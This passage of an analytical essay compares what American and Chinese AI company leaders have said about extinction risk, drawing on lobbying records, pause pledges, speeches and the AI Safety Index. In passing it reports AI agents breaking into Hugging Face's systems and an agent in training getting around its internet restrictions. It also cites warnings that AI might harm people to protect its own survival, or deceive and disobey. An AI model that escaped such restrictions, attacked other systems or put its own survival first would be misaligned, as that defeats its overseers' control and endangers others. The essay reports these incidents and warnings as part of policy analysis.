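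The dates of the earliest statements are also evidence against the view that they were marketing. Altman published his blog post ten months before OpenAI was announced, and Musk's warnings are older. Amodei cites AI risk research he worked on in 2016, five years before he co-founded Anthropic. The paper he cites is mostly about accidents, such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase, so it is evidence of an early interest in safety but not of concern about extinction. Early statements are also weak evidence of later beliefs because people change their minds.

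An employee at one of the leading labs told Lovely that they had discussed this privately with "basically everyone relevant" and that it was usually "quite a genuine concern". This is weak evidence, because the source is anonymous and works in the industry.

Altman said least about extinction from late 2023 to 2025, when OpenAI was raising tens of billions of dollars, which doesn't fit neatly with the theory that he talked about it to attract investors. If he was simply reporting his beliefs, something must have reassured him, but OpenAI wrote in July 2023 that it had no solution for controlling a superintelligence, and it has never announced one. Most likely, his beliefs have changed less than what he says, and he talks about the danger when it suits the occasion.

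The labs' lobbying is a better test of the charge of regulatory capture. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have imposed binding safety duties on developers of the largest models. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, New York legislator Alex Bores accused technology companies of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite, and pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. A company that stoked fear to bring about regulation would be unlikely to oppose it. Supporters of the capture theory could reply that OpenAI wants a single national law that it can help write, and OpenAI did call for national rules in September 2026.

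The theory fits Anthropic less well. The company supported transparency laws in California and New York, but these laws exempt smaller companies, which makes them a poor way to burden competitors. In November 2026 Amodei also opposed any federal law that would broadly stop states from passing stricter rules or protect AI companies from lawsuits.

### What the companies did

Anthropic used to promise in its safety policy to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models. It dropped that promise in February 2026, four weeks after Amodei's essay about extermination. Semafor reported that under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This follows from Amodei's view that stopping alone is useless when others carry on. But a company is most tempted to cut corners in a close race, when the old promise would still have applied.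 At the UN in September, Amodei said, "We will slow down as much as necessary," which sounds like the old pledge but leaves Anthropic to decide what is necessary.

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. It also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects to work on security, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. In early September it began releasing a new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. On 20 September an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access, and OpenAI said it would pause all other training of its most capable models. It then reportedly shelved a model planned for October. Anthropic also suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer.

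These pauses are weak evidence of what lab leaders believe about extinction. Each of OpenAI's pauses followed an incident, and any company whose product had broken into another company's computers would have had legal reasons to stop and fix it. The pauses did cost money, though, and a company that only wanted to look responsible could have found a cheaper way to do so.

Altman told the Security Council that before anyone trains a model, there should be a strong case that it will stay under control. Earlier that month, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up responsibly at full speed for much longer. By Altman's standard, OpenAI should be close to stopping again, even if nothing else goes wrong.

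Musk has committed to less than the other leaders. He replied "Dario is right" to the September essay, then added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. At the trial, he had tried and failed to keep xAI's safety record out of evidence, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* (2026).

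Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue for its mission. Outsiders can't check most of this, but he does say that the filters that block help with biological weapons account for close to 5% of the cost of running some of its models.

Amodei's promise to let in outside evaluators is easier to check, and OpenAI made the same promise. Anthropic has begun working with some evaluators, but in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz wrote that the labs were not giving them full employee access, partly to protect trade secrets. He also wanted Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every developer joined it, including those in China. Such a pause would remove only the first of Amodei's three objections: authoritarian states might get ahead, the world would lose the benefits of AI, and he believes Anthropic can build it safely.

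## What Chinese company heads have said in speeches and interviews

The heads of Chinese AI companies talk openly about AGI and superintelligence, and several say they are trying to build one or the other. Few have said that either could end badly for humanity. Remarks from Zhipu, Moonshot AI and the security company 360 come closest, but none is a plain warning that AI could kill everyone.

The table sorts remarks by the worst danger the speaker named on that occasion. Someone who named no danger in one speech may have named one in another.

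| Speaker | Occasion | Worst danger named |
|---|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek | Investor meeting, May 2026 | None in the published answers |
| Chen Deli, DeepSeek (researcher) | World Internet Conference, November 2025 | Lesser harm: end of work, social upheaval |
| Zhang Peng and Tang Jie, Zhipu | Unknown, by mid-2025 | Existential risk, but only in paraphrase |
| Zhang Peng, Zhipu | Xueqiu interview, probably 2026 | Plays the worry down |
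| Yang Zhilin, Moonshot AI | AGI-Next summit, January 2026 | A threat to humanity, as a hypothetical |
| Yan Junjie, MiniMax | World AI Conference, July 2025 | None |
| Jack Ma, Alibaba | World AI Conference, August 2019 | Dismisses the worry |
| Eddie Wu, Alibaba | Apsara Conference, September 2025 | None |
| Robin Li, Baidu | VivaTech, May 2024 | Dismisses the worry |
| Pony Ma, Tencent | World AI Conference, 2018 | None, but wants AI to be "controllable" |
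| Liang Rubo, ByteDance | Staff meeting, January 2024 | None |
| Zhou Hongyi, 360 | Company forum, March 2023 | Close to loss of control |
| Kai-Fu Lee, then an investor | Book, 2018 | Lesser harm: unemployment, inequality |

A Chinese executive who says AI should be "safe and controllable" is not necessarily acknowledging a risk of catastrophe. 安全 means both "safety" and "security", and 可控 ("controllable") is a stock term in government documents that can refer to what a chatbot is allowed to say. The more specific terms are 失控 (loss of control), 灭绝 (extinction) and 生存风险 (existential risk).

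### Liang Wenfeng and DeepSeek

DeepSeek's head, Liang Wenfeng, rarely speaks in public. In 2025 Reuters reported that Beijing had instructed the company "not to engage with the media without approval", a line quoted in the Future of Life Institute's notes on DeepSeek. The reported instruction covered all subjects, so it doesn't show that the government objects to talk of extinction in particular.

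Liang gave two long interviews to the Chinese business outlet Waves, in 2023 and 2024. Both came before the instruction, so it can't explain what he said in them either. In the second, he treated AGI as a goal rather than a danger, and said it might take two, five or ten years but would arrive within our lifetimes.

The longest record of Liang's views since then is a leaked document that purports to be the transcript of an online talk he gave to investors on 20 May 2026. He spoke for nearly four hours, while DeepSeek was raising its first outside money, and the document spread on the Chinese internet in July. Huxiu's *梁文锋投资者交流会* (2026) printed the text with a warning that neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed it. Huxiu had no recording to check it against, and speech-recognition software and an AI editor had produced the text without separating the speakers. Individual phrases could easily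 be wrong, but the main points recur often enough to be fairly reliable.

In that text, translated and annotated in *Revisiting Liang Wenfeng’s Four-Hour Transcript From a 2030 Vantage Point* (Wu, 2026), Liang describes progress towards AGI as a ladder. The first step was chain of thought, in which a model reasons through a problem in stages. The current one is agents, which use software to carry out tasks. Next comes continual learning, where a model keeps learning from experience as an employee does, without needing another huge training run. After that, Liang expects what he calls a singularity, when AI can do everything a human can and develops its own successor, which then develops a better one. The last step is robots.

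Liang expects this singularity to be gradual. When an investor asked whether AGI would arrive without any critical point, he agreed but said progress would be "non-linear" because AI can speed up AI research, according to The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting*, which contains only a selection of thirteen questions and answers. He also said the first purpose of DeepSeek's next model is to help build the one after it. AI could not yet do this work on its own, he said, but was already very useful alongside people.

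Liang told investors that this process was the fastest route to AGI. Four months later, the same process led Dario Amodei to call for a slowdown. The Beijing red lines that Zhang Peng signed in 2024 would allow what Liang says DeepSeek does now, since people still direct the work. They would allow the singularity he describes only if people explicitly approved and helped with each round of self-improvement. Liang does not say in the published answers whether anyone would do this.

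He comes closest to naming a harm in a remark about jobs. He said a model that could learn continually might study inside a company for two months and then "replace everyone under heaven". But he was explaining which ability AI still lacks, and he did not present replacing every worker as a problem.

Liang also talks a great deal about restraint, which *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak* (Feng, 2026) noted is not a quality people associate with technology founders. He means restraint about money, whereas in the American debate the word usually means building AGI more slowly. DeepSeek gives its models away, prices its service to recover the cost of its machines in ten months, and did not try to hold on to the users who arrived in early 2025. Liang suggested that AI might eventually account for 10% of global GDP, and said that a company that tried to keep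 all of that for itself would fail. He calls restraint a strategy because it raises DeepSeek's chances of building AGI.

None of the thirteen questions that The Low Down published is about danger. One investor asked whether human taste and intuition would still matter once AI could evolve by itself. Liang could have discussed control in his answer, but he said that AI already has taste and intuition and lacks only the ability to keep learning. The newsletter called parts of the transcript sensitive and left much of it out, so the omitted parts may include a question about danger.

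Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, wrote in Foreign Policy on 31 August 2026 that Liang and Zhipu's Tang Jie had both recently discussed AGI in public. *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* (Xiao, 2026) says they stressed "long-term development, safety evaluation, and responsible deployment," but quotes neither man directly. Liang's published answers to investors discuss long-term development but not safety evaluation. Xiao describes the two men together, so the safety part may apply mainly to Tang, or she may know of remarks by Liang that have not circulated.

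Other people at DeepSeek have spoken publicly about risks. On 7 November 2025, the researcher Chen Deli represented the company at the World Internet Conference, a state-backed event held every year in Wuzhen. He was on a panel of the "Six Little Dragons", six technology companies from Hangzhou. Liang did not attend, but Wang Xingxing, who founded the robot maker Unitree, came in person, according to Geopolitechs' *Full Transcript*.

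Chen said he was optimistic about the technology but pessimistic about its effect on society. He said people would eventually be free of all work, which "might sound good but will actually shake society to its core". Reuters reported that he expected AI to take over the remaining human jobs within ten to twenty years, and that he wanted technology companies to defend society when that happened.

Chen's remarks were unusually gloomy for an AI company's employee at a government-backed conference, but they were not a warning about survival. He spoke of people being freed from work and did not say that they would die or lose control of the machines. The Future of Life Institute nevertheless cites his remarks in an entry that describes DeepSeek's researchers and policy staff as "engaging a little more with the topic of existential risks". Its other example is a talk on ethical guardrails that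 DeepSeek's head of AI governance gave at an open-source conference in September 2025. Neither example shows anyone at DeepSeek discussing existential risk. In the same entry, the institute also says that the company and its leadership do not discuss extreme risks, which fits the evidence better.

### Zhang Peng and Tang Jie of Zhipu

According to the Future of Life Institute, Zhang Peng and Tang Jie have "acknowledged the need to get prepared for existential risks" and to align superintelligent systems. If either man said this explicitly, it would be the clearest spoken acknowledgement of catastrophic risk from a Chinese lab, but the institute gives no quotation, date or venue. The sentence first appeared in the institute's summer 2025 Index and has remained in later editions, so the remarks must predate Zhang's signing of the superintelligence statement that October.

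The claim is plausible because Zhang had signed the Beijing text on "existential risks" in March 2024 and Tang had signed the Venice one that September. The institute's sentence may even refer to those signatures rather than to a separate speech. Without the original words, we can't tell whether the two men thought existential risk was likely or only that companies should prepare for it.

Zhang gave a long interview to Fang Sanwen, the founder of Xueqiu, a Chinese website for investors. Geopolitechs' *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO* translates it into English but gives no date. Zhang mentions that "last year" an international event drove users of a foreign social-media platform to a Chinese one, and that Zhipu's model helped with the translation. The event was almost certainly the threatened American ban on TikTok in January 2025, when many of its users joined the Chinese app Xiaohongshu.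 The interview would then be from 2026, after Zhang had signed both statements.

Fang asked Zhang about people's fear that more capable AI will take their jobs. Zhang said the question was complicated because this generation of AI can converse with people almost as an equal and may know more than the average person. He said humans have never had to coexist with anything like it. But in every past upheaval, he said, people feared that they faced a huge crisis or would be replaced, and each time they came through and life kept improving. He concluded that AI "may not be an absolute crisis" and might even speed up human evolution.

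Zhang's answer is reasonable for jobs, since earlier technologies did destroy occupations and create others. He was not asked about extinction, and he spoke only of what "may" be true. The same answer would be a poor one about extinction, because any species able to look back on its past crises has survived all of them, so its record of survival doesn't show whether the next danger is small or enormous.

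He had another chance to raise the subject when Fang asked whether the debate over AI had moved beyond the nine objections that the mathematician Alan Turing considered in 1950. Zhang said it basically had not, but he did not mention the one Turing called the "heads in the sand" objection, which is that the consequences of thinking machines would be too dreadful, so we had better hope they are impossible.

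He also told Fang that modern AI is a black box. Its makers can copy a model that behaves very much like a human, but can't take it apart and say exactly why it works. Amodei starts from the same fact when he argues that training can produce destructive behaviour nobody intended. Zhang thought accepting this was sensible, because earlier methods that people could fully explain had proved exhausting and run into too many problems, while the black-box approach had produced surprisingly good results.

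Zhipu divides the route to AGI into five levels: absorbing knowledge, reasoning, self-learning, rudimentary consciousness and full consciousness. Zhang put current models around the middle of the third level, so by his account the biggest steps are still ahead. Free Malaysia Today's *China’s Zhipu AI says full artificial superintelligence unlikely by 2030* (2025) reported that in September 2025 he had doubted full superintelligence would arrive by 2030. This may explain why he signs warnings about very advanced AI but sounds relaxed about the AI he sells. He was more serious in his Changsha speech, where he treated safety governance as an unsolved problem.

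### Yang Zhilin and Yan Junjie

On 10 January 2026, Zhipu and Tsinghua University held the AGI-Next summit in Beijing. According to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, the keynote speakers were Tang Jie; Yang Zhilin of Moonshot; Lin Junyang, who led the technical work on Alibaba's Qwen models; and Yao Shunyu, a principal researcher at Tencent who used to work at OpenAI. The technology account Cyber Zen Heart published a transcript.

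Yang ended his keynote by recounting that he had asked Kimi, his company's model, whether people should keep developing AGI and superintelligence when these might threaten humanity. Kimi answered that they should, because giving up would mean giving up on how far human civilisation could go, and fear of the risk was no reason to stop. Yang evidently agreed, since he went on to promise many more generations of the model.

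Of the eight Chinese company heads, Yang came closest here to raising the end of humanity in his own speech rather than in a text he signed. But he raised it only as a premise and let a chatbot answer. A "threat to humanity" could mean anything from tyranny to extinction, and he did not indicate how likely he thought it was. It is also unclear how seriously he meant the exchange, which was a neat way to end a talk to AI researchers.

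Yang's reasoning nevertheless resembles that of Amodei in the United States, who also says that the technology could be disastrous, that humanity would lose a great deal by forgoing it, and that he will therefore build it. But Amodei devoted most of a 20,000-word essay to the danger, while Yang discussed it for a minute or two at the end of a technical talk.

At the opening day of the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Yan Junjie of MiniMax predicted that AGI would certainly arrive and that no single company would control it. One of his reasons was that every developer aligns its models differently. He said some want a reliable programmer and others want a companion with high emotional intelligence, so many kinds of model will survive.

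Yan used "alignment" to mean choosing a product's character, not in the sense it has in the extinction debate. Both uses are correct, because developers rely on similar training methods for both. A search for 对齐, the Chinese word for alignment, will therefore return many remarks unrelated to catastrophe.

### Alibaba, from Jack Ma to Eddie Wu

Jack Ma debated the danger of AI with Elon Musk on stage at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 29 August 2019, less than two weeks before Ma retired as Alibaba's chairman. They spoke in English for about 45 minutes.

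Musk said that people underestimate AI because they picture it as a clever human, and that it will be far cleverer than the cleverest human. He said the biggest mistake he saw AI researchers make was assuming that they themselves were intelligent. He also hoped that humanity would turn out to be more than a "biological bootloader" for digital superintelligence. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to a larger one.

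Ma disagreed with nearly all of it. He said it was impossible for machines to control humans, because people invented computers and no computer has ever invented a person. He expected AI to give everyone a twelve-hour working week. Musk replied that he very much disagreed.

Ma's argument has an obvious gap, because people do not always control what they make. Parents do not always control their children, and no human can now beat the best chess programs that people have written. Ma could have answered that a chess program has no ambitions outside chess, which is close to what Yann LeCun argues, but he mostly relied on his confidence in people.

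Eddie Wu, Alibaba's current chief executive, is much more ambitious about AI than Ma was. On 24 September 2025, he told the company's annual Apsara Conference in Hangzhou that AGI was now a certainty and only a beginning. He said the final goal was "artificial superintelligence" that improves itself and surpasses humans in every area. He described three stages in which AI first learns from people, then assists them by acting on its own, and finally surpasses them by learning directly from the physical world and upgrading itself.

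Wu expected superintelligence to cure diseases, invent materials, solve the problem of clean energy and perhaps make interstellar travel possible. He also said that Alibaba would spend more than its existing three-year computing budget of 380 billion yuan (over $50 billion). Alibaba's shares rose on the news to their highest price in almost four years.

Wu's third stage broadly matches the event that American lab heads fear most, but he presents it as the final reward. This does not prove that he sees no risk, since he was speaking to customers and shareholders at his company's own trade event, where an executive has every reason to describe the benefits. The Future of Life Institute, which looks at more than one speech, finds that Alibaba's leaders "rarely engage with the subject publicly".

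Wu announced that Alibaba was aiming for superintelligence. Four weeks later, the statement calling for a ban on developing it was published with Zhang Peng among its signatories.

### Baidu, Tencent and ByteDance

Robin Li of Baidu has never spoken about AI causing human extinction, but not because he is unfamiliar with the idea. In March 2015, at the Boao Forum, a conference for politicians and executives on the Chinese island of Hainan, he interviewed Musk and Bill Gates on stage and asked Musk about his warnings. Musk compared AI to nuclear energy, which is easy to release and hard to contain safely, and said that researchers should therefore put safety first.

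Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, sounded unworried at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris, in May 2024. He said AGI was more than ten years away and added, according to CNBC, "My fear is that AI technology is not improving fast enough." The two remarks are consistent, since someone who thinks AGI is remote has little reason to fear it yet. But the second is also a joke at the expense of people who are afraid, made a year after the heads of three rival labs had signed the extinction statement.

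At the World AI Conference in 2018, Pony Ma of Tencent proposed that AI should be available, reliable, comprehensible and controllable. "Controllable" could refer to loss of control, but Tencent presented the four words as general ethical principles, mostly for products such as medical software and self-driving cars. In May 2023, two weeks before the extinction statement, Ma told shareholders that AI was an opportunity on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. He advised patience for commercial reasons rather than out of fear, saying that Tencent need not rush out half-finished products because in an industrial revolution it hardly matters who shows off the light bulb a month earlier.

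Liang Rubo of ByteDance told a meeting of all staff in January 2024 that the company had become slow. He said it had not discussed GPT seriously until 2023, while the better start-ups in the field had been founded between 2018 and 2021. Chinese media reported the speech widely. The meeting was about ByteDance's competitiveness and was unlikely to cover human survival, so the speech is at most a sign of his concerns that winter.

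### Zhou Hongyi, Kai-Fu Lee and Wang Xiaochuan

Zhou Hongyi made the most alarming remarks of any head of a Chinese company that trains large models, though he is outside the eight in this comparison. He runs 360, a Beijing company that is best known for antivirus software and also developed a chatbot. At a company forum in March 2023, he predicted that AI would become conscious between GPT-6 and GPT-8 and turn into a new species. He said it might learn to upgrade itself, and people would then face unpredictable security challenges.

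Zhou described a self-upgrading species that people can't predict, which is very close to describing loss of control, although he did not say what would happen to humans. He often makes dramatic statements, and he sells cybersecurity products. He did not want anyone to stop developing the technology. He argued that failing to develop it would be the greatest insecurity, and his company was about to release its own model. The period he was forecasting began in September 2026, when OpenAI released the first GPT-6 model.

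Kai-Fu Lee, a Taiwanese-born computer scientist who once ran Google's business in China, wrote in *AI Superpowers* (2018) that the idea of a superintelligence that destroys people was a distraction from "the real AI crisis" of mass unemployment, inequality and people's loss of purpose. He thought AGI needed several scientific breakthroughs and was probably decades away. Lee was an investor at the time and did not found the model developer 01.AI until 2023, so this doesn't count as a company head's view. The book also predates ChatGPT, and he may have changed his forecast since.

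Baichuan founder Wang Xiaochuan talks about AGI mostly in connection with medicine, which his company now specialises in. He has treated creating an AI doctor as the real test of AGI. Like Wu in his Apsara speech, Wang describes his hopes for AGI here without saying what he fears.

### The summer and autumn of 2026

Xi Jinping gave the keynote at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, held from 17 to 20 July 2026. According to DigiChina's *Forum*, his decision to speak there showed how much the subject matters to the Chinese government. Xiao quotes him as saying that countries must "ensure that AI is always under human control". He also wanted laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency response systems.

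Xi's demand that AI always stay under human control is relevant to extinction risk, but he did not say what would happen if people lost that control. Any Chinese company head could still have repeated the demand and credited him.

They had a second occasion that same month, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Xiao notes that an open model made by Zhipu reportedly helped contain the attack. This gave Zhipu more standing than most companies to discuss how to stop AI that has gone beyond its instructions. Xiao herself drew the lesson that the two countries need to be able to work together when AI fails unexpectedly.

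The third occasion was Amodei's call in September to slow down, which Altman and Musk endorsed within days. The best-documented reply from inside a Chinese lab came from a machine-learning engineer at DeepSeek, surnamed Liu. Arab48's *مهندس في "ديب سيك" يحذر من احتكار الذكاء الاصطناعي المتقدم* (2026) reported that he had posted his objections on WeChat, the Chinese messaging service. He did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to make the most advanced AI cheap and open to everyone, and he compared one company's control of AGI to Nazi Germany getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. DeepSeek did not adopt his view or announce one of its own.

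Liu's comparison is as dark as anything the Americans said that month, but he is warning about the people who control AI rather than about humans losing control of it. If such a monopoly were permanent and brutal enough, it would count as an existential catastrophe, though not as extinction.

The two fears also lead to opposite policies. If the main danger is monopoly, it makes sense to give everyone the most powerful models, as Liu wants. If it is terrorism or loss of control, open release makes things worse, because users can strip out a model's safeguards and the developer can't recall the copies. Amodei's plan would do more to address terrorism and loss of control, but it could make monopoly worse because it depends on the leading companies agreeing on limits among themselves. Liu has a point there, since a plan for those companies to coordinate won't reassure someone who distrusts them.

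Chinese company heads repeatedly bring up monopoly. Yan told his Shanghai audience that no single company would control AGI. Zhang told Fang that he did not expect the market to shrink to a single winner while the technology was still changing quickly. Liang told investors that nobody could keep the profits of AI to himself. Unlike Liu, all three were reassuring people that a monopoly would not happen, and each runs a company that would suffer from one. Who will own AI seems to be these men's first concern when they consider how it could go wrong.

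The US–China dialogue on AI, which Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to restart, gave company heads another reason to comment. In an article, Xiao, an academic, proposed that the two governments begin with misuse by terrorists and criminals, then move on to malfunctioning systems and wider social effects such as unemployment. She also suggested emergency contact points for serious AI incidents. She cites Liang and Tang only as evidence that Chinese labs have become more willing to discuss preparing for AGI.

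### Where the remarks were made

Most of these remarks were public and reached a Chinese audience.

| Venue | Speaker | Host | Audience | Language | Press present? | Reached Chinese media? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World AI Conference, Shanghai, August 2019 | Jack Ma, with Elon Musk | Central ministries and the Shanghai government | Officials, companies, researchers | English | Yes | Yes |
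| VivaTech, Paris, May 2024 | Robin Li | A French trade fair | International technology companies | English | Yes | Yes |
| Apsara Conference, Hangzhou, September 2025 | Eddie Wu | Alibaba | Customers, developers, investors | Chinese | Yes | Yes |
| World Internet Conference, Wuzhen, November 2025 | Chen Deli | A state-backed organisation | Officials, companies | Chinese | Yes | Yes |
| AGI-Next, Beijing, January 2026 | Yang Zhilin, Tang Jie | Tsinghua University and Zhipu | AI researchers and companies | Chinese | A technology account published a transcript | Yes |
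| Investor meeting, online, May 2026 | Liang Wenfeng | DeepSeek | Investors | Chinese | No | Yes, through a leak |
| Xueqiu interview, probably 2026 | Zhang Peng | Xueqiu | Private investors | Chinese | Xueqiu conducted it | Yes |
| World AI Conference, Shanghai, July 2026 | Xi Jinping | Central ministries and the Shanghai government | Officials, companies, researchers | Chinese | Yes | Yes |

Altman and Amodei had to answer senators or brief the Security Council, and Musk testified in court. Nobody at the venues in the table could compel a company head to answer a question about catastrophe. Senator Blumenthal read Altman's old blog post back to him, while Fang and DeepSeek's investors asked mainly about technology, competition and profit.

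Language seems to have made little difference to what executives said about the risk. Jack Ma and Robin Li, who spoke English to international audiences, were the most dismissive. Chen gave his gloomy forecast in Chinese at a state-backed conference, and Yang, speaking Chinese to his peers in Beijing, mentioned a threat to humanity. If Chinese executives were hiding their fears from the domestic public, we would expect them to speak more frankly abroad, but in this small set they didn't.

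Liang's investor meeting is the only venue where the speaker expected privacy. The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* relayed a report on the transcript by Yicai, a state-owned outlet, so his words reached the Chinese press despite the reported restriction. No journalists were in the meeting, so the restriction can't explain what he left out. But he was raising 50 billion yuan, which gave him a reason to keep the conversation on what AGI would be worth, though he was frank about problems such as DeepSeek's shortage of chips and the unsolved problem of continual learning.

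## Studies that compare the two countries, and what silence can show

Few studies compare what people in the United States and China say about extreme risks from AI, and none of the main ones asked company heads what they believe. The AI Safety Index comes closest, because the Future of Life Institute grades companies from both countries and looks at what their leaders say. Two other collections mainly quote officials and academics.

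### The AI Safety Index

One of the 37 indicators in the July 2026 Index is "Extreme-Risk Transparency & Engagement". For this indicator, the Future of Life Institute assesses whether a company and its leaders publicly recognise that AI could cause a catastrophe, and whether they raise the subject themselves and support their statements with evidence. It also considers how often and how specifically they speak about it, and how prominent the occasion is. Blog posts, testimony, interviews and signed statements count, but technical papers and formal safety frameworks don't, because other indicators cover them.

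The institute defines catastrophic outcomes to include existential risks, mass casualties and "societal-scale disruption", which is probably why it counts a DeepSeek researcher's forecast about the end of work as engagement with extreme risk.

Staff collected public evidence up to 3 June 2026, so the Index misses everything company heads said after the attack on Hugging Face in July. They preferred companies' own documents to press reports. They say they used the same search protocol for every company, but their account of the method doesn't list the search terms or languages.

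The institute also emailed the companies a survey of about 35 questions. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Zhipu answered it, while Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, xAI and the French company Mistral did not. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, has warned about AI for over a decade, so a missing answer is poor evidence that a company's head is unworried. The survey's four parts cover whistleblowing, outside testing, companies' internal use of their models, and safety practices and teams, and none of them covers leaders' beliefs. Zhipu is the one Chinese company whose head has signed warnings, and the institute did not use the survey to ask why he signed.

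Seven outside reviewers graded the evidence, though not every reviewer graded every domain. They graded six broad domains rather than individual indicators, and each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator. The extreme-risk indicator is one of ten in the "Information Sharing" domain; another is whether a company publishes the standing instructions it gives its chatbot. Leaders' statements were therefore not graded separately. Anthropic got a B+ for Information Sharing, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a B-. Zhipu, Alibaba Cloud and xAI all got a D, although Musk told a jury that AI could kill everyone and Alibaba's leaders hardly mention the subject.

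The institute's written assessments are more useful. It found no discussion of extreme risks by DeepSeek's leaders, growing engagement by Zhipu's and very little by Alibaba's.

The verdict on Alibaba Cloud is a single sentence that cites no source. If no speech was given, there would be none to cite, but readers can't tell how hard the staff looked. The two links in the DeepSeek entry lead to Reuters and the South China Morning Post, which both publish in English. Most of the evidence on DeepSeek and Zhipu comes from earlier editions of the Index.

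The institute tried to be fair to the Chinese companies. It gave reviewers a guide to Chinese AI regulation so that they would not expect Chinese companies to follow the Western habit of publishing voluntary safety documents. It also criticised Western companies, describing Meta's communications on AI risk as historically muted.

The institute campaigns on this issue. It organised the 2023 pause letter and the 2025 superintelligence statement, and another of its indicators records whether a company has endorsed that statement. One reviewer, David Krueger of the University of Montreal, initiated the 2023 extinction statement, and another, Zeng Yi, signed it. Axios pointed out in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that the institute has long advocated aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several prominent panel members share its concerns. This is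 more reason to doubt the grades than the list of who signed what, which anyone can check.

### Two collections of quotations

*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) examines how experts in each country describe the most serious dangers. Wasil and Durgin started their Chinese search with 通用人工智能, the usual term for AGI, and used the results to find further terms, such as 生存风险 (existential risk) and 对齐 (alignment). Durgin, who is fluent in Chinese, translated statements that had no English version.

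Wasil and Durgin found similar fears in both countries. Computer scientists at Peking University had written that if AI reached a certain level and an "intelligence explosion" followed, the default result would "inevitably be catastrophic". The director of a network security laboratory at Guangzhou University had warned that AI systems might harm people to defend their own "right to survive". Wasil and Durgin attributed concern about existential risk to an "influential minority" of Chinese scholars.

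Their study contains very little about company heads and quotes only one, Dario Amodei, from his 2023 Senate testimony. Experts at leading AI companies were eligible, but for China they gave priority to government officials and to people at leading academic institutions that regularly advise the government, and for the United States they concentrated on policymakers and statements to government bodies. This method was likely to find more American company heads than Chinese ones, because only the Americans testify before Congress.

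Wasil and Durgin also included only statements that acknowledge the risks. A search like this can show that some Chinese experts are worried, but not how many, because any number of dismissive remarks would leave the results unchanged. The two researchers describe their own method as subjective and their findings as illustrative.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, compiled *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) for the narrower purpose of showing that China is willing to coordinate on AI. MIRI therefore had no reason to look for Chinese statements against coordination, and the memo has no matching section on the United States.

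The edition of 13 October quotes Xi Jinping, several other officials and a few academics, but no company heads. It quotes Zeng, who told the UN Security Council in 2023 that there would be a risk of AI "causing the extinction of humankind". It also quotes TC260, China's main standards body for cybersecurity and AI, which in September 2026 called for vigilance about the possibility that AI development could exceed "human anticipation and control". TC260 listed deception and disobedience among the risks of AI models.

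MIRI's July edition introduced a quotation from Xi by stating that he had warned AI "could escape human control". In the quotation, he called for measures to "forestall loss of control", which is a little weaker. The October edition dropped the introduction.

Both collections leave out Zhang Peng of Zhipu. Wasil and Durgin quote the Beijing statement on existential risks, which he signed, but their note on its major signatories names three Chinese scientists and two Western ones. MIRI does not mention his signature on the call to prohibit superintelligence, though it would have suited the memo well. If these studies missed the best-documented Chinese company head, their failure to quote any other Chinese company heads is very weak evidence that those heads said nothing.

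Academics dominate both collections partly because of their role in Chinese politics. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) write in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that academics are often the main channels for policy ideas and frequently advise senior Party leaders. They found that the 2023 extinction statement helped make AI safety a legitimate policy concern in China, though secondary to economic growth. A Chinese company head worried about extinction could therefore reasonably leave the subject to a Tsinghua professor, who has better access to the government and no product to sell.

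### A test of the small numbers

The Index covers five companies that count as American here, including Google DeepMind, and three Chinese ones. The heads of three of the five American companies signed the 2023 extinction statement. None of the heads of the three Chinese companies is on the Center for AI Safety's list of signatories.

If the three signatures had been distributed at random among the eight heads, all three signers would have been American in 10 of the 56 possible combinations, or about 18% of the time. Most statisticians would not call the difference between the two countries significant.

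The answer depends heavily on which companies we include.

| Companies included | Western heads who signed | Chinese heads who signed | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Index's eight | 3 of 5 | 0 of 3 | 10/56, or 18% |
| The same, without DeepSeek | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | 10/35, or 29% |
| The eleven that were established in May 2023 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 6 | 10/165, or 6% |
| All fourteen in the comparison | 3 of 6 | 0 of 8 | 20/364, or 5% |

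These figures are only illustrative, because the calculation treats the signatures as random draws. The Future of Life Institute chose its eight companies in 2026, mostly for the strength of their recent models, and DeepSeek did not exist when the statement came out. The signatures were also not independent. The text spread among people who knew one another, and once the heads of two rival labs had agreed to sign, the head of the third had more reason to join them.

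Of the same eight heads, only Zhang signed the 2025 superintelligence statement. That one signature is too little evidence to conclude that the Chinese heads are more worried, since a signature placed at random among the eight would go to a Chinese head with probability 3/8, or 38%.

A larger sample would help to establish whether Chinese heads sign less often, but it would not explain why.

### Why a company head might say nothing

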